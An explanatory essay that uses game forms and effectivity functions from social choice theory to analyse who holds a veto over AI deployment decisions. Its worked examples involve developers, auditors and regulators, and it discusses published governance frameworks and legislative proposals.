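# Effectivity functions and game forms for multi-party vetoes over deployment decisions

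## Veto rights, game forms and effectivity functions

Social choice theory, a branch of economics and philosophy, studies how a group turns its members' wishes or votes into one decision. Part of it examines which results people can bring about, alone or with others. Two of its tools are useful when several parties share control of a decision. A game form is a complete description of a decision procedure, and an effectivity function lists what each group of participants can guarantee. Together they give an exact meaning to the claim that someone holds a veto.

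Economists and mathematicians developed these tools to study committees and constitutions. In their survey, *Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms*, Peleg and Holzman (2017) give town councils and the UN Security Council as typical committees. Deployment, the decision to release an AI system to users, is a new application of the theory, so the deployment examples below are illustrations and not published results.

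### What "a veto over release" leaves open

Suppose three parties decide what happens to a newly trained AI system. Party 1 is the developer, party 2 is an outside auditor and party 3 is a government regulator. The possible outcomes are full release (r), limited release (l), say to a few hundred vetted customers, and hold (h), where the system stays inside the developer's company. Exactly one outcome must happen. A coalition is any nonempty group of parties, including a single party, so three parties make seven coalitions.

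Now suppose the three sign an agreement containing the words "each party has a veto over release". This wording is unclear. If the auditor objects, must the developer hold the system, or may it still go ahead with a limited release? If the developer can note the objection and release anyway, did the auditor ever have a veto? If the regulator privately thinks the system unsafe but signs, has anybody violated the regulator's rights?

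Real arrangements have such gaps. In 2026 the White House and several AI companies published a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which gives tasks to an internal team at each company, an external auditor and a committee of the board. The Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, objected that it leaves unclear when and how the government can intervene. Anyone writing down what the government can block under the commitment would have to guess.

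### A vote that needs three signatures

In a simpler case without limited release, only r and h remain, and each of the three parties either signs or refuses. The outcome is r (release) if all three sign and h (hold) otherwise. The parties, their available actions and the rule assigning an outcome to every combination of actions make up a complete game form. Of the eight combinations, one leads to r and seven lead to h. The game form does not include the parties' preferences, which is how Kroupa and Teheux (2014), in *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power*, distinguish it from a game.

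A coalition is effective for a set of outcomes if it has a joint action that keeps the outcome in that set whatever the other parties do. Formally, let π be the function from joint actions of all parties to outcomes. Coalition T is effective for the set B if T has a joint action s such that π(s, q) is in B for every joint action q of the parties outside T. T must choose s without knowing q, and the same s must work for every q. If T could keep the outcome in B only by learning the others' actions and then reacting, it would not be effective for B in this sense.

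The auditor can guarantee h by refusing to sign, so it is effective for {h}. It is not effective for {r}, because its signature does not secure r if someone else refuses. It is effective for {r, h}, but so is everyone, since that set contains every possible result. Even together, the auditor and the developer cannot force r, because the regulator can refuse.

The effectivity function, usually written E, assigns to each coalition all the sets of outcomes for which that coalition is effective. For the three-signature vote, the full function fits in a small table.

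| Coalition | Sets for which it is effective |
|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | {h} and {r, h} |
| {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | {h} and {r, h} |
| {1, 2, 3} | {r}, {h} and {r, h} |

Any party can force h alone, but forcing r takes all three, so two parties together have no more power than one.

A coalition can veto an outcome if it is effective for the set of all other outcomes. *Representation of effectivity functions in coalition proof Nash equilibrium* (Keiding and Peleg, 2002) likewise treats forcing the result into a set as equivalent to precluding everything outside it. In the signature vote, the only outcomes are release (r) and hold (h). Each party can force h, so each party can veto release. No party can veto a hold, because no party can force r.

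Describing only what a party cannot do can hide this asymmetry. In *Beyond Ability*, a paper on the logic of group power, Wang (2026) considers two voters who cannot pass a bill and distinguishes the one who can block it from the one who cannot. Wang mentions the containment of AI systems, though not votes on deployment, as one motive for the distinction. All three parties in the signature vote are voters who cannot pass a proposal but can block it.

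When limited release is again a possible outcome, a veto over r means effectiveness for {l, h}. Its holder can prevent full release but may have no say in which of the other two outcomes happens. Being able to force h is a stronger power. Suppose the regulator strikes one of the three outcomes and the developer then picks from the remaining two. The regulator can veto either r or l, but not both, because if it strikes r, the developer may choose l. It is therefore effective for {l, h} and for {r, h} but not for {h}. A list of the outcomes that each party can block would not show this limit, which is why an effectivity function records sets of outcomes instead.

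A prominent role in the procedure doesn't guarantee a veto either. Peleg and Holzman retell an example by the economists Leonid Hurwicz and David Schmeidler in which one player, the kingmaker, names one of the other two, who then picks the outcome. If the regulator is the kingmaker, whichever party it names may pick r or any other outcome, so the regulator can't prevent anything alone. Neither can the developer or the auditor, since the regulator may name the other one. But any two parties can force any outcome together. The regulator can name a partner who picks the outcome they agreed on, or the developer and the auditor can both plan to pick the same outcome, so that it doesn't matter which of them the regulator names.

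### Adding preferences

A preference profile lists each party's ranking of the outcomes. If nobody is indifferent, the signature vote has eight possible profiles, and the version with r, l and h has 216. A game form and a profile together make a game, and predicting how the parties will play requires both.

The standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no party gains by changing only its own action. Suppose the developer and the auditor prefer to release and the regulator prefers to hold. All three signing is not an equilibrium, because the regulator does better by refusing. If the developer and the auditor sign and the regulator refuses, the result is h. This is an equilibrium, because the regulator gets what it wants and neither of the others can change the result by withdrawing its signature. A different preference profile could give different equilibria,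 but the table of powers would not change.

We describe rights without preferences because a right should hold whatever its owner wants. The regulator's power to stop a release should be the same whether it fears the system or likes it, and should stay the same under its next director. A practical reason is that an agreement has to cover systems that nobody has trained yet, about which nobody has preferences. Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, likewise leaves preferences out of the constitution, assuming that everyone knows the rights but that preferences may be private.

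An older approach defined rights in terms of preferences. The economist Amartya Sen proposed in 1970 that a person with a right must be decisive over at least one pair of outcomes. If she prefers the first to the second, society must not choose the second while the first is available, and vice versa. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, explain what is wrong with this definition, using an example from earlier work by Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura.

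Two people each own a white shirt and a blue one, and each is free to wear either. WB means that person 1 wears white and person 2 wears blue, and the other outcomes are labeled the same way. From best to worst, person 1 ranks the outcomes WW, BB, WB, BW, and person 2 ranks them WB, BW, WW, BB. They choose at the same time, and neither knows anything about the other's tastes. If each picks the shirt whose worst possible outcome is less bad, both wear white. But person 2 prefers WB to WW, and WB was also possible. Under Sen's condition, with person 2 decisive over that pair, the outcome violates person 2's right to choose a shirt, even though person 2 chose it freely.

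The same thing can happen with signatures. The regulator would rather hold but signs anyway, perhaps because it misread the audit or because the developer offered a concession on something else, and release follows. The regulator's veto has then failed on an account like Sen's. On the effectivity account, the regulator had the veto and didn't use it, which seems a much better description.

Still, Pattanaik and Xu doubt that motives can always be left out. The right to practise a religion stops an employer from firing a believer because of her religion, but not for other reasons, and a game form does not represent the employer's reasons. An auditor's veto raises the same difficulty. A developer may be free to change auditors, but not to do so as punishment for refusing to sign, and the table above does not distinguish the two cases.

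### Where the concepts came from

In *Rights, Games, and Social Choice* (1981), the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that a right is a group's power to restrict the choice of outcome to some set. Peleg and Peters (2010), in *Constitutions, effectivity functions, and game forms*, explain that Gärdenfors's full system of rights is the collection of all pairs of a coalition and a set in which it has a legal claim to have the outcome fall. Under mild conditions, this collection is an effectivity function.

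In *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, Moulin and Peleg (1982) arrived at the same object independently, through the study of voting. They defined it as a relation between coalitions and sets of outcomes that holds when the coalition can force the result into the set. They examined the blocking power of groups within a committee whose members can coordinate their votes, and whether the result would be stable.

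In 1998 Peleg joined the two lines of work. Peleg defines a constitution as a set of rights, an assignment of those rights to groups, and a rule that gives the sets of outcomes each group can attain by using its rights. These determine an effectivity function, which describes the powers of each group. Peleg then looks for a game form that gives every group exactly these powers, so that everyone can exercise their rights at the same time. One of Peleg's examples is an office where nobody may smoke in the presence of a non-smoker. Any group that includes a non-smoker can force clear air but cannot force smoky air. This matches the row for a single party in the signature vote, with "clear" in place of h and "smoky" in place of r.

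### Having a move and having a veto

Peleg reports that other authors who model rights with game forms equate having a right with merely having certain strategies available, rather than with having power over outcomes. Peleg declines to argue about which view is more suitable.

The difference can be large for deployment decisions. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes a draft bill that the AI developer Anthropic circulated among US lawmakers in 2026. Under the bill, an independent evaluator who found an imminent threat of catastrophic harm would have 72 hours to inform the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The evaluator can report, so it has a right on the view that strategies are rights. But reporting does not keep the model off the market, since the department may decline to ask for a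 suspension and the judge may decline to order one. The department cannot block a release alone either. It can do so together with the judge, but only when the threat is grave enough. Writing out the effectivity function is a quick way to see that the evaluator has no veto.

The other view also has merit, because many rights protect the freedom to act regardless of the outcome. An evaluator's freedom to report is worth protecting even if the department ignores the report, and an effectivity function does not represent that freedom. Deb (2004) distinguishes three dimensions of rights (protocol, autonomy and power) and proves that the effectivity function captures everything relevant about rights in a game form only under a certain condition. A dispute over who can stop a release is about power, so the effectivity function is the natural place to start.

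McQuillin and Sugden (2009), in *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*, argue that game forms contain too much information about rights and effectivity functions too little. The signature vote illustrates the problem with game forms. The parties might sign simultaneously or one after another, each seeing the earlier signatures. These are different game forms, but they have the same table of powers.

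The second half is more troubling, because an effectivity function doesn't show whether a party can sign away a freedom. McQuillin and Sugden imagine a mine owner and a worker under two sets of rules. Under one, the employment contract can bind the worker to attend the owner's church. Under the other, the worker decides about church whatever the contract says. Both have the same effectivity function: the worker alone can stay unemployed and choose whether to attend, the owner alone can refuse to hire, and the two together can bring about any outcome. Auditors' vetoes can differ in the same way. One auditor might be able to promise its signature irrevocably in its contract with the developer, while another might be barred from doing so, yet each could still force a hold by refusing both the promise and the signature. If the parties want a veto that its holder cannot bargain away, they have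 to write that into the agreement separately.

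## Writing deployment vetoes as an effectivity function

The table of powers for the signature vote was easy to fill in because the procedure was complete. Agreements and laws usually describe powers in words and leave out much of the procedure. To turn such a description into an effectivity function, an analyst lists the outcomes and the coalitions, enters each stated power as a set of outcomes, and adds the powers that follow from these. The analyst then checks that no coalition is effective for the empty set, which contains no outcome.

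### From clauses to a table

Suppose the developer (1), the auditor (2) and the regulator (3) sign an agreement with four clauses. Nobody can force the developer to release a system. The auditor can block full release. The regulator can block limited release, perhaps because it dislikes a company choosing which customers get a powerful system first. If all three agree on an outcome, it happens.

With outcomes r, l and h, the developer's clause becomes the set {h}, the auditor's {l, h} and the regulator's {r, h}. The three parties together are effective for every nonempty set of outcomes.

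The rest of the effectivity function follows from two rules. The first is monotonicity, which means that a coalition effective for a set is also effective for every set that contains it. For example, a developer that can guarantee h can also guarantee "h or l". The second is that every coalition is effective for the full set {r, l, h}, as before.

The function E is superadditive if it meets the following condition for all coalitions S and T with no members in common: if B is in E(S) and C is in E(T), then B ∩ C is in E(S ∪ T). Together, the coalitions can keep the outcome in both B and C, because S can take the action that keeps it in B while T takes the action that keeps it in C.

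Here the auditor's set {l, h} and the regulator's set {r, h} have only h in common, so together the two can force a hold, even though no clause gives them that power.

| Coalition | Stated in the agreement | Smallest sets after applying both rules |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | {h} | {h} |
| {2} | {l, h} | {l, h} |
| {3} | {r, h} | {r, h} |
| {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | nothing | {h} |
| {1, 2, 3} | every nonempty set | {r}, {l} and {h} |

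Peleg gives an example with the same structure, taken from Gibbard. Angelina can stay single, marry Edwin or marry the judge. Edwin can refuse to marry her, and so can the judge. Neither man alone can keep her single, but the two together can.

Superadditivity doesn't combine two powers of the same party. If the regulator "may block full release and may block limited release", this could mean that it can block only one of them, like the regulator that strikes a single outcome in the previous section, or that it can block both at once. If it can block both, the entry is {h}. The drafters have to decide which they mean.

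This agreement has a bigger gap because it does not specify who can bring about a full release. The table gives that power only to all three parties together, since it includes nothing beyond the stated powers and their consequences. But a lawyer might assume that the developer is free to do whatever nobody has blocked. On that reading, the developer and the auditor can force r without the regulator, which has no power over r. The developer and the regulator can likewise force l. This larger table also satisfies both rules, and all four clauses are true of it, so even a complete list of vetoes does not settle who can make a release happen.

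### Grants that no procedure can honour

Suppose one clause gives the developer final authority over full release and another lets the auditor veto it. The developer is effective for {r} and the auditor for {l, h}, and these sets have no outcome in common. By superadditivity, the developer and auditor together would be effective for the empty set.

A procedure that granted both powers would have to give the developer an action that leads to r whatever the others do, and the auditor one that avoids r whatever the others do. No procedure can do this, because if both took those actions, the outcome would have to be both r and not r. The usual fix is to make the developer's authority subject to the auditor's approval, so that the developer and auditor can force r together but the developer cannot force it alone.

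Checking the parties in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose the developer's investors insist on changing its right in the four clauses, so that nobody can make it shelve a finished system entirely. Its set is now {r, l}, while the auditor still has {l, h} and the regulator {r, h}. Any two of these sets share an outcome, but no outcome is in all three, because there are only three outcomes and each party can block a different one.

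The full test is to take any group of coalitions, no two of which share a member, and check that the sets granted to them have at least one outcome in common. An agreement passes automatically if every set granted to a coalition smaller than the whole group contains the hold, h, because h is then always a shared outcome. A hundred parties could each have a veto over release without contradiction, as long as no coalition short of all hundred has a right to go ahead.

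Peleg proves that some game form gives the parties exactly the listed powers if and only if the list is monotonic and superadditive. The theorem assumes that all the parties together can bring about any outcome. A law that forbids release even when the developer, auditor and regulator all want it violates this assumption, so either r should be removed from the outcomes or the legislature should be added to the parties.

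### Choosing the outcomes

A veto over full release ({l, h}) is weaker than a veto over any release, limited or full ({h}), because it still lets the developer sell to a few hundred vetted customers.

Changing the list of outcomes can therefore change a right even when the clause that grants it stays the same. If the drafters merge r and l into a single outcome called "release", the auditor's {l, h} becomes {release, hold}. This is the full set of outcomes, which every party can guarantee anyway, so an auditor who could block full release now appears to have no veto.

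Splitting an outcome can also weaken a veto. If limited release covers both access for a few hundred vetted customers and access for any business that applies, an auditor that can block only full release cannot prevent either. An auditor that agreed to the clause expecting only vetted customers to get access has less protection than it thought.

The same problem arises with time, since a ninety-day hold and a permanent hold are different outcomes. It seems wise to settle the list of outcomes before negotiating over vetoes, and to treat two results as separate outcomes if any party cares about the difference.

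With n parties and m outcomes, there are (2ⁿ − 1)(2ᵐ − 1) pairs of a nonempty coalition and a nonempty set of outcomes. That is 49 pairs for three parties and three outcomes, and 961 for five of each. Recording only each coalition's smallest sets keeps the table readable.

### Rights and obligations in Peleg's model

An effectivity function records coalitions' powers but not the rules that produced them. Peleg's model of a constitution, introduced in the previous section, represents them separately. If α(S) denotes the rights assigned to coalition S, and γ gives the sets of outcomes that S can attain by using those rights, then E(S) = γ(S, α(S)).

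Suppose a private auditor has the right to refuse certification, and a refusal blocks full release. A new law might transfer this right to a government laboratory, which changes α and gives the laboratory {l, h}. Or the law might leave the right with the auditor but make a refusal block limited release too, which changes γ and gives the auditor {h}. Someone with only the old and new tables would see that powers had changed, but might not be able to tell whether the law changed α or γ.

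The model also allows a group to have a right that none of its members has. In the marriage example, each person alone has only the right to stay single, while Angelina and Edwin together have the right to marry, as do Angelina and the judge. Similarly, when releasing a system requires joint approval, the approvers have the right to release it only as a group.

Peleg counts obligations as rights, including the obligation to pay taxes. In the office example from the previous section, the smoking ban is the only "right" in the constitution. Counting obligations is useful for vetoes because the auditor's power to block release depends on the developer's duty not to release without a certificate. Without that duty, the developer could release even if the auditor refused. Peleg makes the same point about property, which needs a rule against stealing.

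Giving a party more "rights" can therefore leave it with less power. A developer that accepts the duty to wait for a certificate can no longer force r. Peleg also assumes that everyone acts legally, both alone and in coalitions. So the effectivity function describes what parties can do when everyone follows the rules, and enforcement is a separate problem.

### The OpenAI and Microsoft board

In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board that it shared with Microsoft. The board approved decisions by either company to deploy a model above a certain capability threshold, but had no say over whether to train one. GPT-4 was the first deployment it reviewed.

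Since either company might deploy a model, there are four outcomes: OpenAI alone deploys it, Microsoft alone does, both do, or neither does. The board can force "neither" by refusing approval. Each company can presumably decline to deploy the model itself, but it can't stop the other from deploying it. A company can force a deployment only with the board's approval.

OpenAI's statement doesn't specify the board's membership or voting rule. If each company appointed half the members and approval required a majority, either company could block the other. If OpenAI appointed most of the members, Microsoft might be unable to block anything. The statement also doesn't specify where the threshold is, who decides whether a model has crossed it, or what happens after the board refuses approval. Whoever decides whether a model has crossed the threshold could avoid the board by deciding that it hasn't.

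It is unclear whether the board still exists. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the board's role might evolve. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI's February 2025 account of its safety governance, doesn't mention the board, and neither do the decision-making rules the company published that April. This suggests that the board no longer has a regular part in release decisions, but it doesn't establish that the companies have dissolved it.

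### OpenAI's directors and safety committee

Those rules are in an appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for models that could cause severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews each deployment that the policy covers. It may recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or propose different conditions. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may do so without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The group is therefore effective only for the full set {r, l, h} and has no veto.

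The extent of the board of directors' power depends on how one reads the sentence saying that the board may, where necessary, reverse a decision or mandate a revised course of action. Taken literally, it lets the directors turn a refusal into a release or a release into a refusal. They are then effective for {r}, {l} and {h}, and the chief executive can guarantee nothing against their wishes. On a narrower reading, the directors can only stop releases. They can then force h, as can the chief executive by declining to release, and a release needs both, as in a signature vote with two signatories.

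The February 2025 update fits the narrower reading better. In it, OpenAI wrote that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. But the later appendix lets the committee review decisions and demand information, and gives the power to reverse decisions to the board. It is unclear whether the committee can still stop a release without the other directors, or who decides that a concern has been resolved.

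A more serious gap is that the appendix doesn't require the chief executive to wait for the directors before releasing a model. If the release comes first, the directors can only withdraw the model, so the list needs a fourth outcome, "released, then withdrawn". The directors can then force "held or withdrawn", which is weaker than forcing a hold, and much weaker if the model can do its damage in a week.

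OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, adds an obligation not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce it. In Peleg's model this could take r away from the chief executive. But under the *Preparedness Framework* the chief executive also decides whether to accept the remaining risk, so the person under the obligation judges whether it applies. The governance framework gives the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of these risks for EU purposes, without a stated power to stop a release. Outside evaluators may contribute evidence, but neither framework gives them a veto.

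These powers may soon change. OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the framework's highest threshold for cybersecurity capability.

### A government power to block training

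Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the US government to have a veto. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines five principles for legislation and rejects a full pause. The fullest summary of the veto is in a hostile commentary, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). According to that summary, the government could block commercial release, as well as internal training or deployment, if the risk were unacceptable and the government followed a defined administrative process. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, describes blocking on a related ground, when capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

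The outcomes r, l and h cannot express this proposal, because all three assume that the model already exists. A better list is no training, training without use, internal use only, and commercial release. A block on release is effective for the first three outcomes, a block on internal deployment for the first two, and a block on training for "no training" alone. The developer can also force "no training" by not starting. The government cannot make a company train a model, so any outcome beyond "no training" requires the developer to act and the government not to block it.

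The government has these powers only if the risk is unacceptable, and a single effectivity function can't express that condition. One solution is to write two functions. In the function for unacceptable risk, the government can force "no training". In the function for acceptable risk, the government can't block anything, and the developer can force commercial release on its own.

Who holds the veto then depends on who decides which function applies. If the agency itself decides whether a model's risk is unacceptable, and nobody can overrule it, it can block any model. If a court must confirm the finding, the agency and the court hold the veto together. InfoCom reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing. If the government could act only after a failed test, a private tester would also hold part of the veto.

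The published summaries do not settle these questions. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly asks who audits the risk assessments that Amodei wants to require, and who decides whether they are good enough. The draft Anthropic bill described in the previous section is more specific, since it requires the Commerce Department and a federal judge to act together.

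Amodei would also leave states free to pass stricter laws, which could add many more veto holders. A state's power to block a release would create a contradiction only if the federal law guaranteed developers a right to release, just as the auditor's veto conflicted with the developer's final authority.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the proposal would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The required wait is an obligation rather than a veto, because the developer may not go ahead even if no official objects. Only the power to extend it works like a veto. A ban would go further. Representative Greg Casar wants to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)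 describes his bill. Under such a law, no coalition of developers, auditors and regulators could lawfully choose release, so the list of outcomes would no longer include it.

### Authorising one use at a time

People often object to a particular use of an AI system rather than to the whole system. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply social choice theory to the control of AI. They argue that each use needs its own authorisation because companies often repurpose their systems. The people affected might vote yes or no before development begins, or they might agree on measurements and binding thresholds that the finished system must meet, such as a maximum level of bias in a program that filters job applications.

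Suppose a system has two possible uses, filtering job applications and writing software. The possible outcomes are both uses, filtering only, software only, and neither. An auditor who can veto filtering is effective for the set {software only, neither}, which means the auditor can guarantee that the outcome is one of those two. If a regulator can veto writing software, the two together can force "neither". Ten uses would give 1,024 outcomes, but Bachmann and colleagues assume that the authorisations are independent, which reduces the problem to ten separate decisions.

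That assumption can fail if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, because users may then be able to use the model for either purpose. If they can, the only outcomes left are "both" and "neither", so the auditor's veto over filtering becomes a veto over the whole system.

Bachmann and colleagues suggest setting thresholds with procedures based on the median, which limit the influence of extreme demands and strategic voting. Suppose three parties propose maximum error rates of 1, 2 and 5 percent. The median is 2 percent, and the strictest party cannot lower it by proposing 0.1 percent instead. Any two parties can fix the threshold by proposing the same number, but one party alone can guarantee nothing. These are the same powers as in the kingmaker example. If the parties adopted the lowest proposal instead, any one of them could block the system by proposing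 a maximum error rate of zero. A median rule therefore suits parties who want a compromise, but not parties who have promised each other vetoes.

The parties must also choose what to measure, and Bachmann and colleagues suggest using the voting methods that groups use to elect committees. They know of no existing work on choosing measurements and thresholds together. Even after the parties have chosen both, it may be unclear whether the finished system has met a threshold, so they allow for another collective decision at that point. If the agreement leaves that judgement to the developer alone, the developer can force a release by declaring that its system has passed.

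## Building a game form from an effectivity function

Once a table of powers is free of contradictions, the parties need a procedure that gives every coalition exactly the powers in the table. A game form that does this is a representation of the effectivity function. For example, if the table gives an auditor a veto over full release only, the game form should not also let the auditor stop limited release.

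### The representation theorem

The consistency test in the previous section relies on Peleg's theorem that an effectivity function has a representation if and only if it is monotonic and superadditive. The theorem assumes that every coalition is effective for the full set of outcomes, no coalition is effective for the empty set, and all the parties together are effective for every nonempty set.

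One direction has a short proof, which shows that every game form obeys both rules. A joint action that keeps the outcome in B also keeps it in every set that contains B. If two coalitions with no members in common can keep the outcome in B and C respectively, they can take both actions at once and keep it in B ∩ C.

This argument holds only if the two actions are compatible. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) gives the example of two people in a room with one chair, where either can sit but not both. An agreement could create the same problem by letting the auditor and the regulator each claim exclusive use of the only secure test site. A game form in Peleg's sense rules this out because it assigns an outcome to every combination of actions, so the drafters would have to decide what happens when both claim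 the site.

### Peleg's construction

The other direction is harder, because it requires a procedure for every table that passes the test. In Peleg's procedure, all parties submit three things simultaneously:

1. a coalition to which the party belongs, and a set for which that coalition is effective;
2. a whole number;
3. a picking rule, which selects one outcome from each nonempty set of outcomes.

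A coalition forms if all its members name that coalition and the same set. Since each party names only one coalition, the coalitions that form never overlap. If any of a party's partners submitted something different, that party joins no coalition and its choice of set has no effect.

The procedure then takes the intersection of the sets submitted by the coalitions that formed. If none formed, all outcomes remain possible. Finally, it adds up the numbers and divides the sum by n, the number of parties. The remainder identifies the party whose picking rule selects the outcome, and a remainder of 0 means party n.

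Let tᵢ be party i's number and uᵢ its picking rule. If coalitions S₁, …, Sₖ form with sets B₁, …, Bₖ, the outcome is uⱼ(B₁ ∩ … ∩ Bₖ), where j is the party identified by t₁ + … + tₙ modulo n.

The picking rule always has an outcome to pick. By superadditivity, S₁ and S₂ together are effective for B₁ ∩ B₂. Adding the remaining coalitions one at a time shows that all of them together are effective for the whole intersection. No coalition is effective for the empty set, so the intersection contains at least one outcome.

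The four-clause agreement from the previous section is an example. Under it, the developer (1) is effective for {h}, the auditor (2) for {l, h}, the regulator (3) for {r, h}, and any two of them for {h}.

Suppose the auditor wants to stop a full release and submits the coalition containing only itself with {l, h}. The developer and the regulator both submit their pair, {1, 3}, with {r, l, h}, which excludes nothing. Both coalitions form, and the intersection is {l, h}. If the numbers are 4, 7 and 2, their sum is 13, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the developer's picking rule selects the outcome. The developer may prefer r, but the most it can get is l. With a different remainder, the auditor's or the regulator's rule would select instead, but still from {l, h}, so r cannot result.

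If the regulator instead submits the coalition containing only itself, with the set {r, h}, the pair does not form and the developer is unattached. The intersection of {l, h} and {r, h} is {h}, so the system stays on hold no matter who picks.

An auditor can waste its veto by asking for too much. Suppose it submits the coalition {2, 3} with {h}, hoping that the regulator will do the same, but the regulator stays with the developer. The auditor is then unattached, all three outcomes remain possible, and r may well result. The auditor can be certain of stopping a full release only if it names itself alone.

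### Why the powers match the table

Every coalition keeps the powers the table gives it. If the table makes S effective for B, all members of S can submit S with B. The coalition then forms, so the intersection lies inside B and every picking rule selects an outcome in B.

Showing that no coalition gains a power is harder. Suppose the table does not make S effective for a nonempty set C. Then S leaves out at least one party, because the coalition of all parties is effective for every nonempty set. We need to show that, whatever the members of S submit, the parties outside S can reply in a way that produces an outcome outside C.

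Suppose all the outsiders submit the coalition of outsiders with the full set of outcomes. Their coalition forms and excludes nothing. Since it includes every outsider, any other coalition that forms lies inside S. Let D be the set of outcomes that remain. By superadditivity, S is effective for D. If D were contained in C, S would also be effective for C by monotonicity, which contradicts the assumption. D must therefore contain some outcome x that is not in C. One outsider can choose a number that makes itself the picker and a picking rule that selects x from D.

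The outsider needs the right number to do this, and in a simultaneous procedure it would have to guess. But a coalition is effective for a set only if it has an action that keeps the outcome in that set whatever everyone else does, even if the outsider guesses correctly.

The construction fails without the numbers. Suppose the developer's picking rule always selected the outcome. Under the agreement with four clauses, the developer and the auditor could then force a full release. They would exclude nothing, the developer would pick r, and the regulator alone could exclude only l. The developer and the regulator could force a limited release in the same way. The table gives neither pair these powers, but the lawyer's larger table in the previous section does. Making the developer the permanent picker would therefore settle that disagreement in the lawyer's favour, perhaps without anyone noticing.

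### Shorter procedures

Peleg's construction proves that a procedure exists, but it is too cumbersome for everyday use. The signature vote has eight combinations of actions. For the same table, Peleg's construction has each party choose from 9 pairs of a coalition and a set, 3 remainders and 2 picking rules. Each party therefore has 54 submissions that differ in effect, which makes 157,464 combinations for the three parties.

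The two procedures also treat inaction differently. In the signature vote, a party that does nothing has withheld its signature, so the system is held. In Peleg's procedure, if the parties fail to coordinate and no coalition forms, the picker may select r, even though each party had the power to prevent it. Parties that want a hold whenever somebody is absent or confused should use signatures, even though the table of powers is identical.

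Peleg points out that a table can have many representations and that separate communities could each choose their own. Two countries could therefore give developers, auditors and regulators the same vetoes through different procedures.

Gurvich (2017) describes another short procedure, voting with veto cards, in *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies*. Each party receives a number of cards, and each outcome has a resistance, the number of cards needed to strike it out. The total number of cards is less than the total resistance, so at least one outcome survives. If several survive, a rule fixed in advance selects one.

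Suppose the developer gets two cards and the auditor and the regulator get one each. Let r and l each have a resistance of 1 and h a resistance of 3. The developer can force a hold by striking both r and l. The auditor and the regulator can each strike either r or l, but not both. Preventing a hold takes three cards, so the developer needs the help of one other party. Forcing one particular kind of release takes all four cards, because the parties must strike both h and the other kind of release. The resulting table differs from the one from the four clauses, but drafters could adjust the cards and resistances to get other tables.

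If each party has one card, each outcome has a resistance of 1, and outcomes outnumber parties by one, then a coalition of k parties can exclude any k outcomes. Coalitions have the same powers under the sequential vetoing in Peleg and Holzman's survey, where parties take turns striking their worst remaining outcome.

A procedure can match the table even if part of it doesn't work. In *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames* (2026), Chen, Ju and Ågotnes imagine two robots that control a warehouse gate. Robot a can open the gate, close it or delegate the decision to robot b, and both send their commands at the same time. Delegation works in one version, but in the other the gate closes whenever a delegates. Both versions have the same effectivity function, because a can force either outcome and b can force neither.

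A regulator that can approve a release, refuse it or refer the decision to an auditor has the same powers as robot a. If every referral ended in a hold because of a fault in the procedure, the table would not show it. Chen and colleagues propose listing, for each joint action of a coalition, exactly which outcomes it leaves open. A working referral leaves open both release and hold, while a broken one leaves only hold. They prove a representation theorem for these lists when there are two parties. The same conditions are not enough for three parties, because overlapping coalitions share a member, who must take the same action in both. Their result for larger groups drops the assumption that separate coalitions can always combine their actions, as with the two people and the chair.

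### The order of moves

Peleg uses the two people with white and blue shirts to show how the order of moves can change rights. If they choose at the same time, each can force only the colour of their own shirt, which is what the constitution grants.

Now suppose person 2 sees person 1's shirt before choosing. Person 2's actions become four plans: always wear white, always wear blue, copy person 1, or do the opposite. Copying guarantees that the shirts match, so person 2 is effective for {WW, BB}, a power that person 2 does not have under the constitution. Person 1 can still choose a colour freely but cannot prevent a match if person 2 wants one.

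The same thing happens in Peleg's procedure if the auditor submits last, after reading the other submissions. Under the four clauses, the auditor can block full release but cannot force a hold. Once it has seen the other numbers, it can name itself alone with the full set, choose a number that makes it the picker, and pick h. It can always pick h, because every set for which the developer, the regulator or the two together are effective contains h. The auditor can then stop limited release too. Since seeing another submission early can give a party an extra veto, the parties must submit simultaneously, for instance in sealed envelopes.

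Yet the order of moves doesn't change anyone's powers in the signature vote, because refusing to sign works equally well first or last. Order does matter for the shirts. When both people choose at once, neither can force a match or a mismatch, but if they take turns, the second person sees the first's choice and can force either.

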